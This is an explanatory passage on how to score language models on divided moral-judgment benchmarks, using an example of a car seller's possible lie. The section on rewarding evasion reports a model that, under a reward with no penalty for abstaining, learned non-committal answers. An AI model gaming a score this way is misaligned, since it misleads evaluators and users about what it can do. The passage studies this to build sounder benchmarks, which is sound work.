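| Agreement with the majority (higher is better) | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Agreement with a random respondent (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Total variation distance (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0 | 1 |
| Credit for any acceptable verdict (higher is better) | 1 | 1 | 1 if the builder accepts it |
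| Credit for saying that the case is unsettled (higher is better) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each model comes first under at least one rule, so the builder has to decide what a good answer is before she can choose a model. In the formulas below, p is the share of people who give a particular answer and q is the share of the model's responses that give it. She can estimate q only by asking the model the question many times, and q may change with the wording.

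### Agreement with the majority or with one person

Majority agreement scores a model on an item by its q for the most popular answer. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) defines majority agreement across a benchmark as the share of valid items on which the model's label matches the majority's. The same paper also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If the majority's label is "wrong" on 90 of 100 items, a model that always answers "wrong" has 90% agreement but a kappa of zero.

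Majority agreement works well when nearly everyone gives the same answer, but it treats a 60–40 split exactly like a 99–1 split. On a divided item the label also depends heavily on who happens to be on the panel. If the builder draws five people at random from a population that is split 60–40, the chance that most of them say "he didn't lie" is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32.

So about 32% of the time she will store the minority's answer, and the model that always says "he lied" will score 0% instead of 100%. With 101 respondents, the risk is about 2%.

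She could instead ask how often the model's answer would match that of a randomly chosen respondent. To calculate this, she multiplies p by q for each answer and adds the results. A model that always answers "he lied" gets 1 × 0.6 = 0.60, and one that gives that answer 60% of the time gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. This rule partly reflects how divided people are, since the highest possible score is 0.60 on this item and 0.99 on a 99–1 item.

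Two random respondents also agree with each other 52% of the time, so the model that always gives the majority answer agrees with people more often than they agree among themselves. Changing any of its answers to the less popular one would lower its score.

### Distance between two sets of answers

If the builder wants a model to reproduce the whole spread of opinion, she can measure the total variation distance between the two sets of shares, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q. For the model that always says "he lied", the distance is ½(|0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0|) = 0.40, so 40% of its answers would have to change to match the respondents'.

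Jensen–Shannon divergence is a common alternative. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), which uses it to compare how people and models label emotions, gives the formula as

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m),

where m is the average of p and q. KL(p‖m) is the sum, over all answers, of p × log₂(p/m). For the same model, m is 0.8 for "he lied" and 0.2 for "he didn't lie". The two KL terms are 0.15 and 0.32, so the divergence is about 0.24. Like total variation distance, it runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap.

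Two models can have the same total variation distance from the human answers but different Jensen–Shannon divergences. Suppose that 60% of people say the seller lied, 30% say he only misled the buyer, and 10% say he did nothing wrong. One model answers in the proportions 70–30–0 and another 50–40–10. Both have a total variation distance of 0.1, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.05 for the first and 0.01 for the second, because the first never gives one of the answers. Even 0.05 looks small, however, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can do well on either measure while giving no support to an answer that one person in ten chose.

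According to the same paper, human percentages are only estimates. If the population splits 60–40 and a model matches that split exactly, the average distance between the model and random panels of five people will still be 0.17.

### The gap on everyday dilemmas

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, applied distributional scoring to dilemmas from the Reddit forum that supplied the longer stories in ETHICS. They collected posts from the second half of 2024 and the verdicts in direct replies. To make it harder for models to recognise the posts, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one, and they kept only the 7.2% of rewrites that the model never flagged as resembling the forum's content. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma.

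The study used ten models, none of which is current, and asked them about each dilemma as many times as there were human judgements of it. It measured the difference between the share of people and the share of model responses that called the behaviour acceptable. With only two possible verdicts, this equals total variation distance. The difference averaged about 0.25 for the GPT models, which did best individually, and 0.28 for the Claude models. Pooling the answers of all the models reduced it to 0.22.

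The gap was small when people nearly all agreed. When they were almost evenly divided, the gap was about 0.30 for the pooled models and 0.34 for the GPT models, and even the best models often gave the same verdict repeatedly.

Part of this increase comes from sampling. With 32 human and 32 model answers, a model with the same tendencies as the commenters would still show an average gap of about 0.10 on an evenly divided dilemma and about 0.04 on one where 95% agree. Sampling therefore doesn't explain most of the gap on divided dilemmas. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar pattern in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The distance between a panel of nine models and 100 human annotators averaged 0.19 on the third of items where people agreed most and 0.35 on the third where they agreed least.

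Russo and colleagues also examined the reasons people and models gave. The ten values models mentioned most often made up 81.6% of all their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. The researchers then prompted models with sets of values sampled from those people tend to mention on the same topic, and report that this improved alignment by 64.3%.

The human verdicts are a limited guide to public opinion because the commenters chose to take part. The commenters had also read the original posts, while the models read the rewrites. Separate groups who read the two versions gave matching answers to 86–92% of questions about the main facts, but a change of tone could still affect a moral verdict.

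### An earlier finding that models exaggerate

Models can turn a mild human preference into a strong one. In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) gave each of four models up to 50,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, and compared their answers with those that people around the world had given in the Moral Machine, an online experiment. Most of the models shared people's preference for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. But several of their preferences were stronger than people's, and Takemoto suggested that models may make "more uncompromising decisions".

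A follow-up study, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), tested 52 models and measured how much more often they spared characters with one feature than with its opposite. For humans over pets, the difference was 0.6 for people and above 0.9 for GPT-4. In a straight choice between the two, people therefore save the humans about 80% of the time and GPT-4 more than 95% of the time. The later versions of GPT-3.5, however, had almost no preference for saving the young, compared with 0.5 for people.

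The results also depend on the prompt. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 preferred to save fewer people, whereas Takemoto had found that it preferred to save more. According to the paper, the difference probably came from Takemoto's instruction to say which case is "better for autonomous driving".

"Uncompromising" may also be unfair, because the human figure is an average over many people. If four-fifths of a crowd always save the humans and the rest always save the pets, the crowd will save the humans 80% of the time, even though every member is as uncompromising as GPT-4. Takemoto also excluded responses that did not clearly choose one of the two cases, which removed about 5% of GPT-4's answers and 20% of Llama 2's. If any of those answers explained why the choice was difficult, they did not affect the scores.

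### A spread of answers is not an open question

Distributional scoring is the right method for a model meant to stand in for a sample of people, for example to predict a survey. It makes much less sense for a model that gives advice. The model that says "he lied" 60% of the time gets a perfect score, yet it tells one buyer that the seller lied and the next that he didn't. A person with a settled view would give the same verdict on two cases that are alike in every relevant way, but this model gives opposite verdicts 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

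Very different states of opinion can also produce the same percentages. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) distinguishes disagreement between people from hesitation within one person, which can signal an unresolved moral conflict. In the study, models asked which of two patients should receive a kidney expressed indecision far less often than people did. If a question offers only two answers, a hesitant respondent has to pick one, and the data don't record the hesitation.

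*Who Owns That?* (2026), which studies disputes over property, measures the distance between human and model answers and also sorts each scenario by whether respondents share a view, form opposing groups or disagree without clear groups. For example, half of the respondents might give a disputed object entirely to Ann and half entirely to Bob, or everyone might divide it equally between the two. The average answer is the same in both cases, but only the first contains a disagreement for a model to recognise.

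A model could recognise that a concept is unsettled by reporting that people are divided and why. Distributional scoring gives such an answer the worst possible score, because respondents were not offered it as an option.

### Credit for any acceptable verdict

To avoid penalising either side, a builder can list the acceptable verdicts and give a point for any of them. If both "he lied" and "he didn't lie" are on the list, the first two models in the table score 1. But it is hard to decide which verdicts belong on the list, and a forced choice between two answers is poor evidence for that decision.

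*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies models that rate other models' output, where people often disagree about the correct rating. It compares asking raters to choose one option with asking them to choose every option they consider reasonable.

In one hypothetical town of 100 people, 60 accept only "he lied" and 40 accept only "he didn't lie". In another of the same size, everyone accepts either answer, but 60 choose "he lied" when they must pick one. A forced choice gives 60–40 in both towns. If a verdict is acceptable when at least half of the respondents consider it reasonable, only "he lied" is acceptable in the first town, while both verdicts are acceptable in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the builder cannot tell from forced answers alone which town she is in. She can easily fix this by adding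 the option "both answers are reasonable".

They also tested five models on ratings of toxic comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first when they scored agreement with the majority, but Mistral Small came first when they compared the shares of raters who would accept each option. (The data were forced choices, so they had to make assumptions about who would have accepted more than one.)

Even with the right data, this rule's threshold of one half is arbitrary. The rule also gives full marks to a model that picks one acceptable verdict without noticing that another is also acceptable, so that model can score as well as one that understands the dispute.

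### Labels based on admissible readings

To reward a model for recognising unsettled cases, the builder needs to know which cases are unsettled, and she cannot identify them from a vote count. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) offers a test that does not rely on counting. It argues that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

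In the car seller item, "lie" has a narrow reading, which requires a statement the speaker believes to be false, and a broad reading, which covers any deliberate deception by what someone says.

| Sentence | Narrow | Broad | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller lied. | false | true | unsettled |
| He would have lied if he had said, "It has never been in an accident." | true | true | yes |
| An owner who knew of no accident would have lied by giving the seller's reply. | false | false | no |
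| If the seller lied, so did his partner, who gave the same reply with the same knowledge and aim. | true | true | yes |

The last sentence is settled even though neither "the seller lied" nor "his partner lied" is. Fine calls such links penumbral connections. His example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "It is pink" and "it is red" are both indefinite, but "it is pink and red" is false, because no way of drawing the line between the two colours makes the blob both.

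He uses this example against theories that treat "indefinite" as a third truth value, or that use degrees of truth. "It is pink and pink" is just as indefinite as "it is pink", so two indefinite halves sometimes make an indefinite sentence and sometimes a false one. One therefore cannot calculate the value of the whole from the values of its parts. A benchmark builder who labelled "he lied" as 0.6 true would have the same difficulty. She can avoid it by working with readings, and can use the connections as test items, since they have definite answers even when the word is unsettled.

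Fine's rule for ambiguous words has the same form, since he counts an ambiguous sentence as true if it is true in each of its senses. The builder therefore doesn't have to decide whether "lie" is vague or has two senses.

She can then score a settled item as usual. On an unsettled item, the model gets the point only if it flags the case as unsettled and identifies the question the verdict depends on. For the car seller, "it depends on whether a true statement can be a lie" is enough, but "people have different values" isn't. She can check that the model can apply both readings of "lie" by asking for a verdict on each, which should be "no" on the narrow reading and "yes" on the broad one.

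Votes still help to find readings, but how they split doesn't determine whether an item is labelled settled or unsettled. An item that splits 90–10 is unsettled if the minority is using an admissible reading, and one that splits 60–40 is settled if the minority misread the story.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a reading is admissible. Fine accepts that a man can be a borderline case of a borderline case of baldness. Similarly, some competent speakers may deny that the broad reading is a proper use of "lie". The builder could accept either the narrow verdict or a flag on such items.

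The scoring rule assumes only that a model shouldn't lose a point for following one established use of a word when another use gives the opposite verdict. This is a weaker claim than Fine's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes some of that theory's rivals, and Fine himself has since proposed a different approach.

### How the rule can reverse a ranking

An invented benchmark has 70 settled and 30 unsettled items. Model X gets 66 of the settled items right. It flags three of the unsettled items and gives plain verdicts on the other 27, matching the majority on 18. Model Y gets 60 settled items right and flags 24 unsettled ones. It matches the majority on three of the remaining six.

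| Rule for the unsettled items | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Match the majority | 66 + 18 = 84 | 60 + 3 = 63 |
| Give any acceptable answer (both verdicts and a flag count) | 66 + 30 = 96 | 60 + 30 = 90 |
| Flag the item | 66 + 3 = 69 | 60 + 24 = 84 |

X leads by 21 points under majority scoring and trails by 15 when only flags earn credit. Neither model's answers have changed.

Majority scoring counts each of Y's 24 flags as a mistake, and many benchmarks outside ethics also mark a model wrong for declining to answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examined four of the best-known tests, including MMLU, and found that none gives credit for abstaining, so a model that rightly declines to answer scores the same as one that fails.

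The result under the last rule, which gives credit on unsettled items only for flags, depends on the mix of items as well as on the models. X is right on 94% of settled items and flags 10% of unsettled ones, while Y is right on 86% and flags 80%. X would win if fewer than about 11% of the items were unsettled. A builder should therefore report the two percentages separately for each model, along with how often the model flags settled items by mistake.

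### The danger of rewarding evasion

Giving credit for flags can reward a model for not committing to an answer. A model that flagged every item in the invented benchmark would score only 30, but the same strategy could get the highest score on a set made up mostly of hard cases.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting a settled item right and estimates the chance that an item is unsettled as s. A flag then earns s points on average, and a plain verdict earns 0.9 × (1 − s). Flagging gives the higher expected score once s is above about 47%. If the builder also deducts a point for each flag on a settled item, a flag earns s − (1 − s) on average, and the threshold rises to about 66%. The size of the penalty therefore determines how sure a model must be that an item is unsettled before flagging it improves its expected score.

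*TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, makes a similar calculation for factual questions. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, a model should answer only when its answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

The danger is greater when people use the score to train a model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal tasks with a reward based on surface features of its answers and no penalty for abstaining. The model learned to write longer answers with more citations and jargon, but it never committed to a position. The paper also proves that being non-committal is the best strategy under any reward of this kind.

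A moral benchmark that gave a point for every "it depends" would encourage the same behaviour. Evasion is harder when the model must identify the point at issue and when the benchmark includes settled items that look difficult. One such item could be a long story about a seller under financial pressure who says outright that his car has never crashed, knowing that it has. He lied on either reading, so a model that answers "this is a complex question" should lose the point.

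### Scoring whether a model is reasonable

Admissible readings help less when people disagree about what is right, such as how much a seller owes a buyer, than when they disagree about what a word means. Snoswell and colleagues point out that different methods of combining people's judgements into one label produce different results, and that there is no principled way to choose between the methods.

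They propose to assess whether a model is reasonable, as people in a society with many moral outlooks expect of one another. It would have to

- give verdicts within an acceptable range,
- justify them with adequate reasons,
- treat morally similar cases alike, and
- make only reasonable mistakes.

On this view, which follows Rawls, the aim is cooperation. People can work with an adviser they disagree with if they can predict how it will respond to reasons. They can also anticipate and guard against its mistakes if those mistakes are reasonable.

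Consistency is the easiest of these to score, and 28 of the 69 surveyed papers already measure it in some form. The builder can write pairs of cases that differ only in irrelevant details, such as whether the seller is selling a car or a boat, and count how often the verdict changes. A model passes if it always follows the narrow reading of "lie" or always follows the broad one. A model that says "he lied" at random 60% of the time fails almost half the pairs. Judging a model's reasons is much harder and requires a rubric or a human reader.

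Snoswell and colleagues do not say how to find the limits of the acceptable range. If the builder polls people about which verdicts they could accept, she may reproduce a shared prejudice, and if she asks philosophers, she has to choose which ones. Competent speakers also apply the word "reasonable" differently. The builder can still start by listing verdicts that people with very different moral views would all reject, such as that the buyer is to blame for having asked about accidents. A model that gives one of these verdicts should lose the point, and the verdicts people still argue about can stay unscored.

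## Wording the question put to the model

All the scoring rules for a divided item depend on how often a model answers that the car seller lied, and this frequency can change with the wording of the question. Suppose the builder asks "Did the seller lie?" 100 times and gets "no" 80 times. She then asks "Did the seller avoid lying?" another 100 times and gets "no" 70 times. The first result suggests the model's judgement is that he didn't lie, and the second suggests the opposite. The model may just tend to answer "no" to both questions.

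Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas. Their preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes two of the experiments. In the first, models and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 22 dilemmas. Where a moral rule conflicted with a better overall outcome, the models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing. The second experiment, with 490 people, found the same preference. In that experiment, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", which people did not, so rephrasing the question could change a model's decision about the same physical action. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the models kept both biases in more naturalistic cases.

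A model biased towards "no" can give contradictory advice. It would answer "no" to a seller who asks "Should I tell the buyer about the accident?" and also to one who asks "Should I keep quiet about the accident?"

Reversing the question reveals such a bias but not its cause. The model might favour the word "no", the option printed second, or one of the two verdicts. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these possible causes by independently varying the direction of the question, the order of the answers and their labels. The experiment ran 1.35 million trials on twenty dilemmas across ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The largest apparent yes–no biases came almost entirely from the answer words and their positions. With several of the newest models, reversing the question made almost no difference, but the full design revealed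 a tendency towards one verdict that persisted under different labels. Asking the models to reason changed these biases but did not remove them.

The labels on the options can change a model's answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's self-driving car experiment with a small Llama 2 model. When they replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of the model's apparent preferences reversed, because it almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. They also found that Takemoto's program had distributed the characters' features unevenly between the two labels, so a preference for a label could look like a preference for saving the young, for example. With balanced data, some models had no significant preference on several of the features.

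Rewording a question can also change its meaning. Someone might think the seller's reply was not acceptable from a professional dealer without thinking it morally wrong, so a model's answers of "not wrong" to one question and "not acceptable" to the other do not necessarily conflict. Before counting such a pair as inconsistent, the builder should ask people both questions to see whether they treat the two as equivalent.

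### The MoralChoice method

In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues developed a method for separating the effects of wording from a model's uncertainty, and later studies have reused much of it. Their survey, MoralChoice, covered 28 models.

The researchers began with short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 of them, one action is plainly better, such as braking for a pedestrian instead of hitting him. GPT-4 drafted these, and three annotators checked each one. Another 680 are ambiguous, such as deciding whether to help a terminally ill mother who asks for help to die. The researchers wrote the first 100 of these, then used another OpenAI model to generate more and reviewed what it produced.

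The models received each scenario in six forms, which combine three question templates with two orders of the actions. One template asks for the letter of the chosen action, another asks the model to repeat that action, and the third asks whether it prefers one action to the other. The models answered each form five times for a clear scenario and ten times for an ambiguous one, each time in a new conversation.

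A set of rules then matched each reply to one of the two actions. An action's "action likelihood" for a given form is the share of valid replies matched to that action, and its "marginal action likelihood" is the average over all six forms.

Finally, Scherrer and colleagues calculated the entropy of the answers (0 for full agreement, 1 for an even split), both for each form separately and for the average over all forms. They also measured consistency, which is 1 minus the average divergence of each form's answers from the overall average. With equally weighted forms, these measures fit together:

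entropy of the overall average = average entropy within forms + inconsistency between forms,

where inconsistency is 1 minus consistency. Three invented models show why the two parts need separating.

| Answers about the car seller | Overall entropy | Entropy within forms | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He lied" half the time in every form | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always "he lied" in three forms, always "he didn't lie" in the other three | 1 | 0 | 1 |
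| Always "he lied" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all forms of the question, the first two models give the same overall mix of answers. The first is uncertain whichever form the builder uses, while the second is confident every time but changes its answer depending on the form.

Most of the real models chose the commonsense action in clear scenarios and were uncertain in ambiguous ones. Some of the smallest models were uncertain even in clear scenarios. Of these, the OpenAI models resembled the second invented model, and the Google and BigScience models were closer to the first. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had clear preferences in most ambiguous scenarios, with an average entropy of 0.7, or roughly an 80–20 split.

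Newer models seem to be even more decisive. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models 302 of the ambiguous scenarios, and 19 of the models leaned towards the action that follows the moral rule. For most companies, newer releases leaned more strongly than older ones.

### Uncertainty is not recognition of an unsettled word

These measures reveal little about whether a model recognises when a word's usage is unsettled. The MoralChoice scenarios are ambiguous because neither action is clearly better. People who disagree about whether to help the mother die usually agree about what "help" and "die" mean.

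A model may also split its answers evenly for reasons unrelated to the case. It may have misunderstood the story, or the builder may have chosen a higher temperature, a setting that makes answers more random and so directly affects entropy. But a model that always follows the narrow reading of "lie" will have an entropy of 0 on the car seller item, even though the word is unsettled there.

The treatment of invalid answers causes a further problem. Scherrer and colleagues excluded replies that chose neither action, and if a form produced no valid reply, they set the likelihood to 0.5. If a model answers "it depends on whether a true statement can be a lie" in all ten runs of one form, the method therefore records complete uncertainty. If it answers "he lied" in one of those runs, the method excludes the other nine and records complete certainty.

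Many studies discourage or exclude such answers. Scherrer and colleagues told models not to reply that they couldn't answer moral questions. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* followed refusals with a second prompt asking the model to choose one of the options. Oh and Demberg, like Takemoto, excluded replies that did not choose a case. In some of these, the model said it could not choose because both cases involved people's deaths, which Oh and Demberg considered a good response in principle.

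A forced choice is useful for finding out which answer a model favours. But a question meant to test whether the model recognises an unsettled case has to let it qualify its answer, and should also let it ask for missing facts. "Did he mean to mislead her?" is a sensible reply to a story that doesn't give his intention. The Reddit forum that supplied stories for ETHICS has a verdict for such cases, "more information required". A refusal differs from a qualified answer or a request for facts because it identifies neither an unclear word nor a missing fact.

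Free-text answers can be scored reliably. Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had a separate model classify them. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored and never assigned opposite verdicts. The results had a median correlation of 0.87 with a separate graded measure of each model's views. Agreement will probably be somewhat lower on qualified answers, because judging whether "it depends" comes with a good reason is harder than classifying a clear decision.

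### Rewordings and irrelevant details

A high benchmark score does not rule out this kind of instability. In *Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics and safety*, Albrecht and colleagues (2022) used a new prompting technique to raise GPT-3 above average human accuracy on the commonsense part of ETHICS. They then reversed its verdicts on existing items by making changes to the text that Imbue, the company where they worked, calls "simple rewordings". Because the team was looking for failures, its examples do not show how often an ordinary rewording would change a verdict.

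In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) measured average effects instead. They collected 30 short stories and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A pleasant story might describe a picnic and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They placed the stories and images before scenarios from MoralChoice, and only the stories before items from two other datasets. In MoralChoice, they measured how likely a model was to choose the action that keeps a moral rule over the one that breaks it.

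The largest effect was on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. In clear scenarios, unpleasant stories lowered its probability of choosing the rule-keeping action by more than 30 points on average, compared with no story. But neutral and pleasant stories lowered it too. Compared with neutral stories, the largest drop for any model was only a little over 10 points, so most of the 30 points came from adding any story. With GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, the stories had no significant effect on the other two datasets. The results therefore give strong reason for caution about small models and long prompts, but weaker reason for caution about emotion.

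*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) also found smaller models more susceptible. Across seven models, adding emotional context reversed the order of reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20% of cases from the justice part of ETHICS. The study's human annotators did not shift in the same systematic way. Shaw and colleagues cite older experiments in which smells and noise did affect people's moral behaviour, though critics have questioned whether they are valid.

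Sensitivity to context is a fault only if the context is irrelevant. Sauter and Schirmer changed scenarios in ways that could matter morally, by spelling out the benefits of breaking a rule, describing the victims' suffering more vividly, or replacing strangers with family. Most of the resulting shifts made models 5 to 15 points more likely to choose the action that breaks the rule. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, people's answers moved in the same direction. They moved most when family was involved (12 points) and least when the question spelled out the benefits (8 points), whereas most models responded most to the benefits. Penalising a model for every shift would therefore also penalise moral sensitivity that people ordinarily show.

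### Are a model's answers evidence of ordinary usage?

Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text written by people who use words like "lie" and "cause" competently. It would be convenient if a builder could learn what those words mean by asking a model instead of recruiting respondents.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) recounts an encouraging earlier study in which GPT-3.5's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. But the actions ranged from yelling at a server to harming another person, so a model could get a high correlation by separating mild cases from severe ones, even if it often differed from people on the hard cases between them. Correlation also doesn't detect exaggeration. It would be perfect if a model placed every action twice as far from the middle of the scale as people did.

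*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychological experiments with four models. GPT-4 came closest to the human results. But even where a model's answers correlated highly with people's, the models tended to exaggerate the effects, partly because their answers varied less. The researchers had raised GPT-4's temperature above the default to get more variety. A hundred answers from one model therefore can't replace answers from a hundred speakers, and how much the model's answers vary depends partly on the temperature setting.

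*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers, most of them about what caused an event and 62 about whether an action was permissible. Each story received 25 yes-or-no answers from people and was classified as "yes", "no" or, if between 40% and 60% said yes, "ambiguous". GPT-4 did best, matching the human classification on 43% of the causal stories and 42% of the moral ones. Always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 47% on the moral stories, since 29 of the 62 were ambiguous.

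In Sauter and Schirmer's more recent survey, which used the same three classes, GPT-4o Mini matched people on 65% of the scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50%. These figures are rough because the survey had only 20 scenarios.

After training a chatbot on text, companies train it further on people's ratings of its answers, and some also use written principles. This later training makes the answers harder to interpret, because it could change how a model uses "lie" or just make it more reluctant to accuse anyone. Nie and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3.5, the later of which had more of this training. Agreement with people rose from 38% to 41% on causal stories but fell from 32% to 20% on moral ones. The margins of error are wide, and the versions may have differed in other ways.

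Agreement between models is not independent confirmation either. In MoralChoice, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 largely agreed on ambiguous scenarios, with correlations of at least 0.75. Their correlations with another group of models, which included all the open-source ones, were at most 0.28. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences explains this. If so, the four models agree because they were trained in a similar way, and their agreement is weak evidence about English usage.

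A model's answers are still useful for finding readings to test. The builder can ask the model for ten ways a competent speaker might defend "he didn't lie", and then check with people whether anyone uses "lie" that way. She should not store a label based only on the model's answer, especially in a benchmark for testing similar models.

### Measuring consistency and certainty instead

Clausen and colleagues propose to avoid disputed labels by measuring a model's consistency and certainty. They call a model semantically consistent if it gives the same judgement when someone paraphrases the scenario, and logically consistent if its judgements follow a guideline it has been given, such as a moral theory. They cite one study that found lapses in logical consistency when the guideline conflicted with Western values, and another that suggests measuring accuracy does not replace measuring consistency.

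Logical consistency is the more useful kind of consistency when a word's meaning is unsettled. The builder already tests it when she asks for a verdict on each reading of "lie", and neither correct answer depends on a vote.

Testing semantic consistency requires deciding what counts as a paraphrase. "Did he lie?" and "Did he deliberately deceive her by what he said?" mean the same thing on the broad reading of "lie" but different things on the narrow one. To avoid choosing between readings, the builder should vary only features that are irrelevant on every admissible reading, such as the seller's name or the order of the options.

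Checking consistency also can't fully replace checking correctness. A model that answers "he didn't lie" to every story, including stories about plain lies, is perfectly consistent and has an entropy of 0. To catch such a model, the builder needs some labelled stories whose answers are settled.

Certainty is harder to use. Clausen and colleagues define one kind by agreement between people and another by agreement between moral theories. Measuring agreement between people means counting votes again. Measuring agreement between theories requires the builder to choose the theories, and most moral theories don't define "lie". For unsettled words, agreement between the admissible readings is a better guide to when a model should be certain.

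### A minimal protocol

For each item, the builder should start with an open question, such as "Did the seller lie? You may qualify your answer, ask for missing facts or decline." She asks it 20 times, each in a new conversation. Another model sorts the replies into five groups: he lied, he didn't lie, it depends (with the reason), more facts needed (with the fact) and declined. A person checks a random sample of the replies and any that are hard to classify.

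She then runs a closed version in eight forms. The model agrees or disagrees with either "The seller lied" or "The seller did not lie", with "agree" printed first or second, and with the answers as words or as lettered options. Ten repetitions of each form give 80 answers. Fewer repetitions would make the model look more certain within each form than it is. If it is equally likely to agree or disagree, the true entropy is 1 bit, but the average measured entropy will be about 0.83 bits with five answers per form and 0.92 with ten, and the shortfall will look like inconsistency between forms.

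Even with 80 answers to an item, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 points between the 40 answers with "agree" first and the 40 with "agree" second. She should therefore estimate the effects of order and labels across the whole benchmark. If running all eight forms on every item costs too much, she can run them on a random sample of items.

As with the answer options in a human survey, a researcher should try the different forms of the question on a few settled items. If a model's verdict on a plain lie changes with the labels, she can't attribute similar changes elsewhere to an unsettled word. To test for distraction, she can add an unpleasant but irrelevant story to some items and compare the results with those for a neutral story of the same length.

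Her report should include

- the model's exact version, the date, the temperature, whether reasoning was switched on, and the full text of every prompt,
- the answers to each form as well as the average,
- entropy within forms and inconsistency between forms, as separate figures,
- the number of qualified answers, requests for facts and refusals, none of them dropped or counted as half a "yes", and
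- how often the open and closed versions led to different verdicts.

For the car seller, the last figure might show that a model chose "he lied" in 70 of the 80 closed answers but replied "it depends on whether a true statement can be a lie" in 15 of the 20 open ones. A benchmark that used only the closed version of the question would have recorded a firm verdict that he lied.

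## Scoring reasons instead of verdicts

Suppose three models all answer that the car seller did wrong. The first model's reason is that he lied. The second's is that he let the buyer believe something false and she relied on it. The third's is that the car was dangerous, a detail that isn't in the story. A benchmark that stores "wrong" as the label marks all three correct.

The difference in reasons matters when the case changes. If the buyer already knew about the accident, the seller's reply could not have misled her, so a model that based its verdict on her reliance should soften it. If the accident only scratched the paint, a model that based its verdict on danger should soften it. A model's verdict on one case is therefore a poor guide to its verdict on the next unless the builder also knows the reasons for it.

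### Matching labels with different grounds

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* compares the reasons that people and models give for the same judgements. Its researchers, at the University of Ljubljana, chose 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each part, and preferred items that seemed to depend on a moral consideration. Seven models and three people from a pool of five judged each item afresh. For three of the five parts, the people and models also chose their reasons from fixed lists. The list for acts judged wrong, for example, contained ten principles, including avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises.

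Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88–89% of items, but their reasons often differed from people's. In one item, someone is asked whether he is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and his excuse for not paying is that he stole the car. All three people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the people labelled it irrelevant, presumably because the toll is due whoever owns the car, while every model labelled it morally wrong. Across all items about excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9% of the time), whereas the three models above chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

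These percentages include items on which the labels differed. But the three models matched the majority on 88–94% of the excuse items, so different verdicts can explain only part of the gap. The fixed list may also explain some of it, because respondents had to choose one main description of the excuse even when more than one applied. For example, stealing a car is both wrong and irrelevant to the toll.

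People also disagreed with one another about reasons. The study measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two respondents both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. For acts in the commonsense part, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the three leading models. Models differed from people only a little more than people differed from each other, but the models resembled one another much more closely. Because the study had five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background, it is better evidence that respondents can choose the same label for different reasons than it is of which reasons most people have.

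### Performance and competence

Haas and colleagues (2026), writing in *Nature*, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of a co-author's university, a model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and is competent if those outputs are also based on morally relevant considerations. Haas and colleagues argue that current tests do not establish competence, and they describe three challenges to building a test that does.

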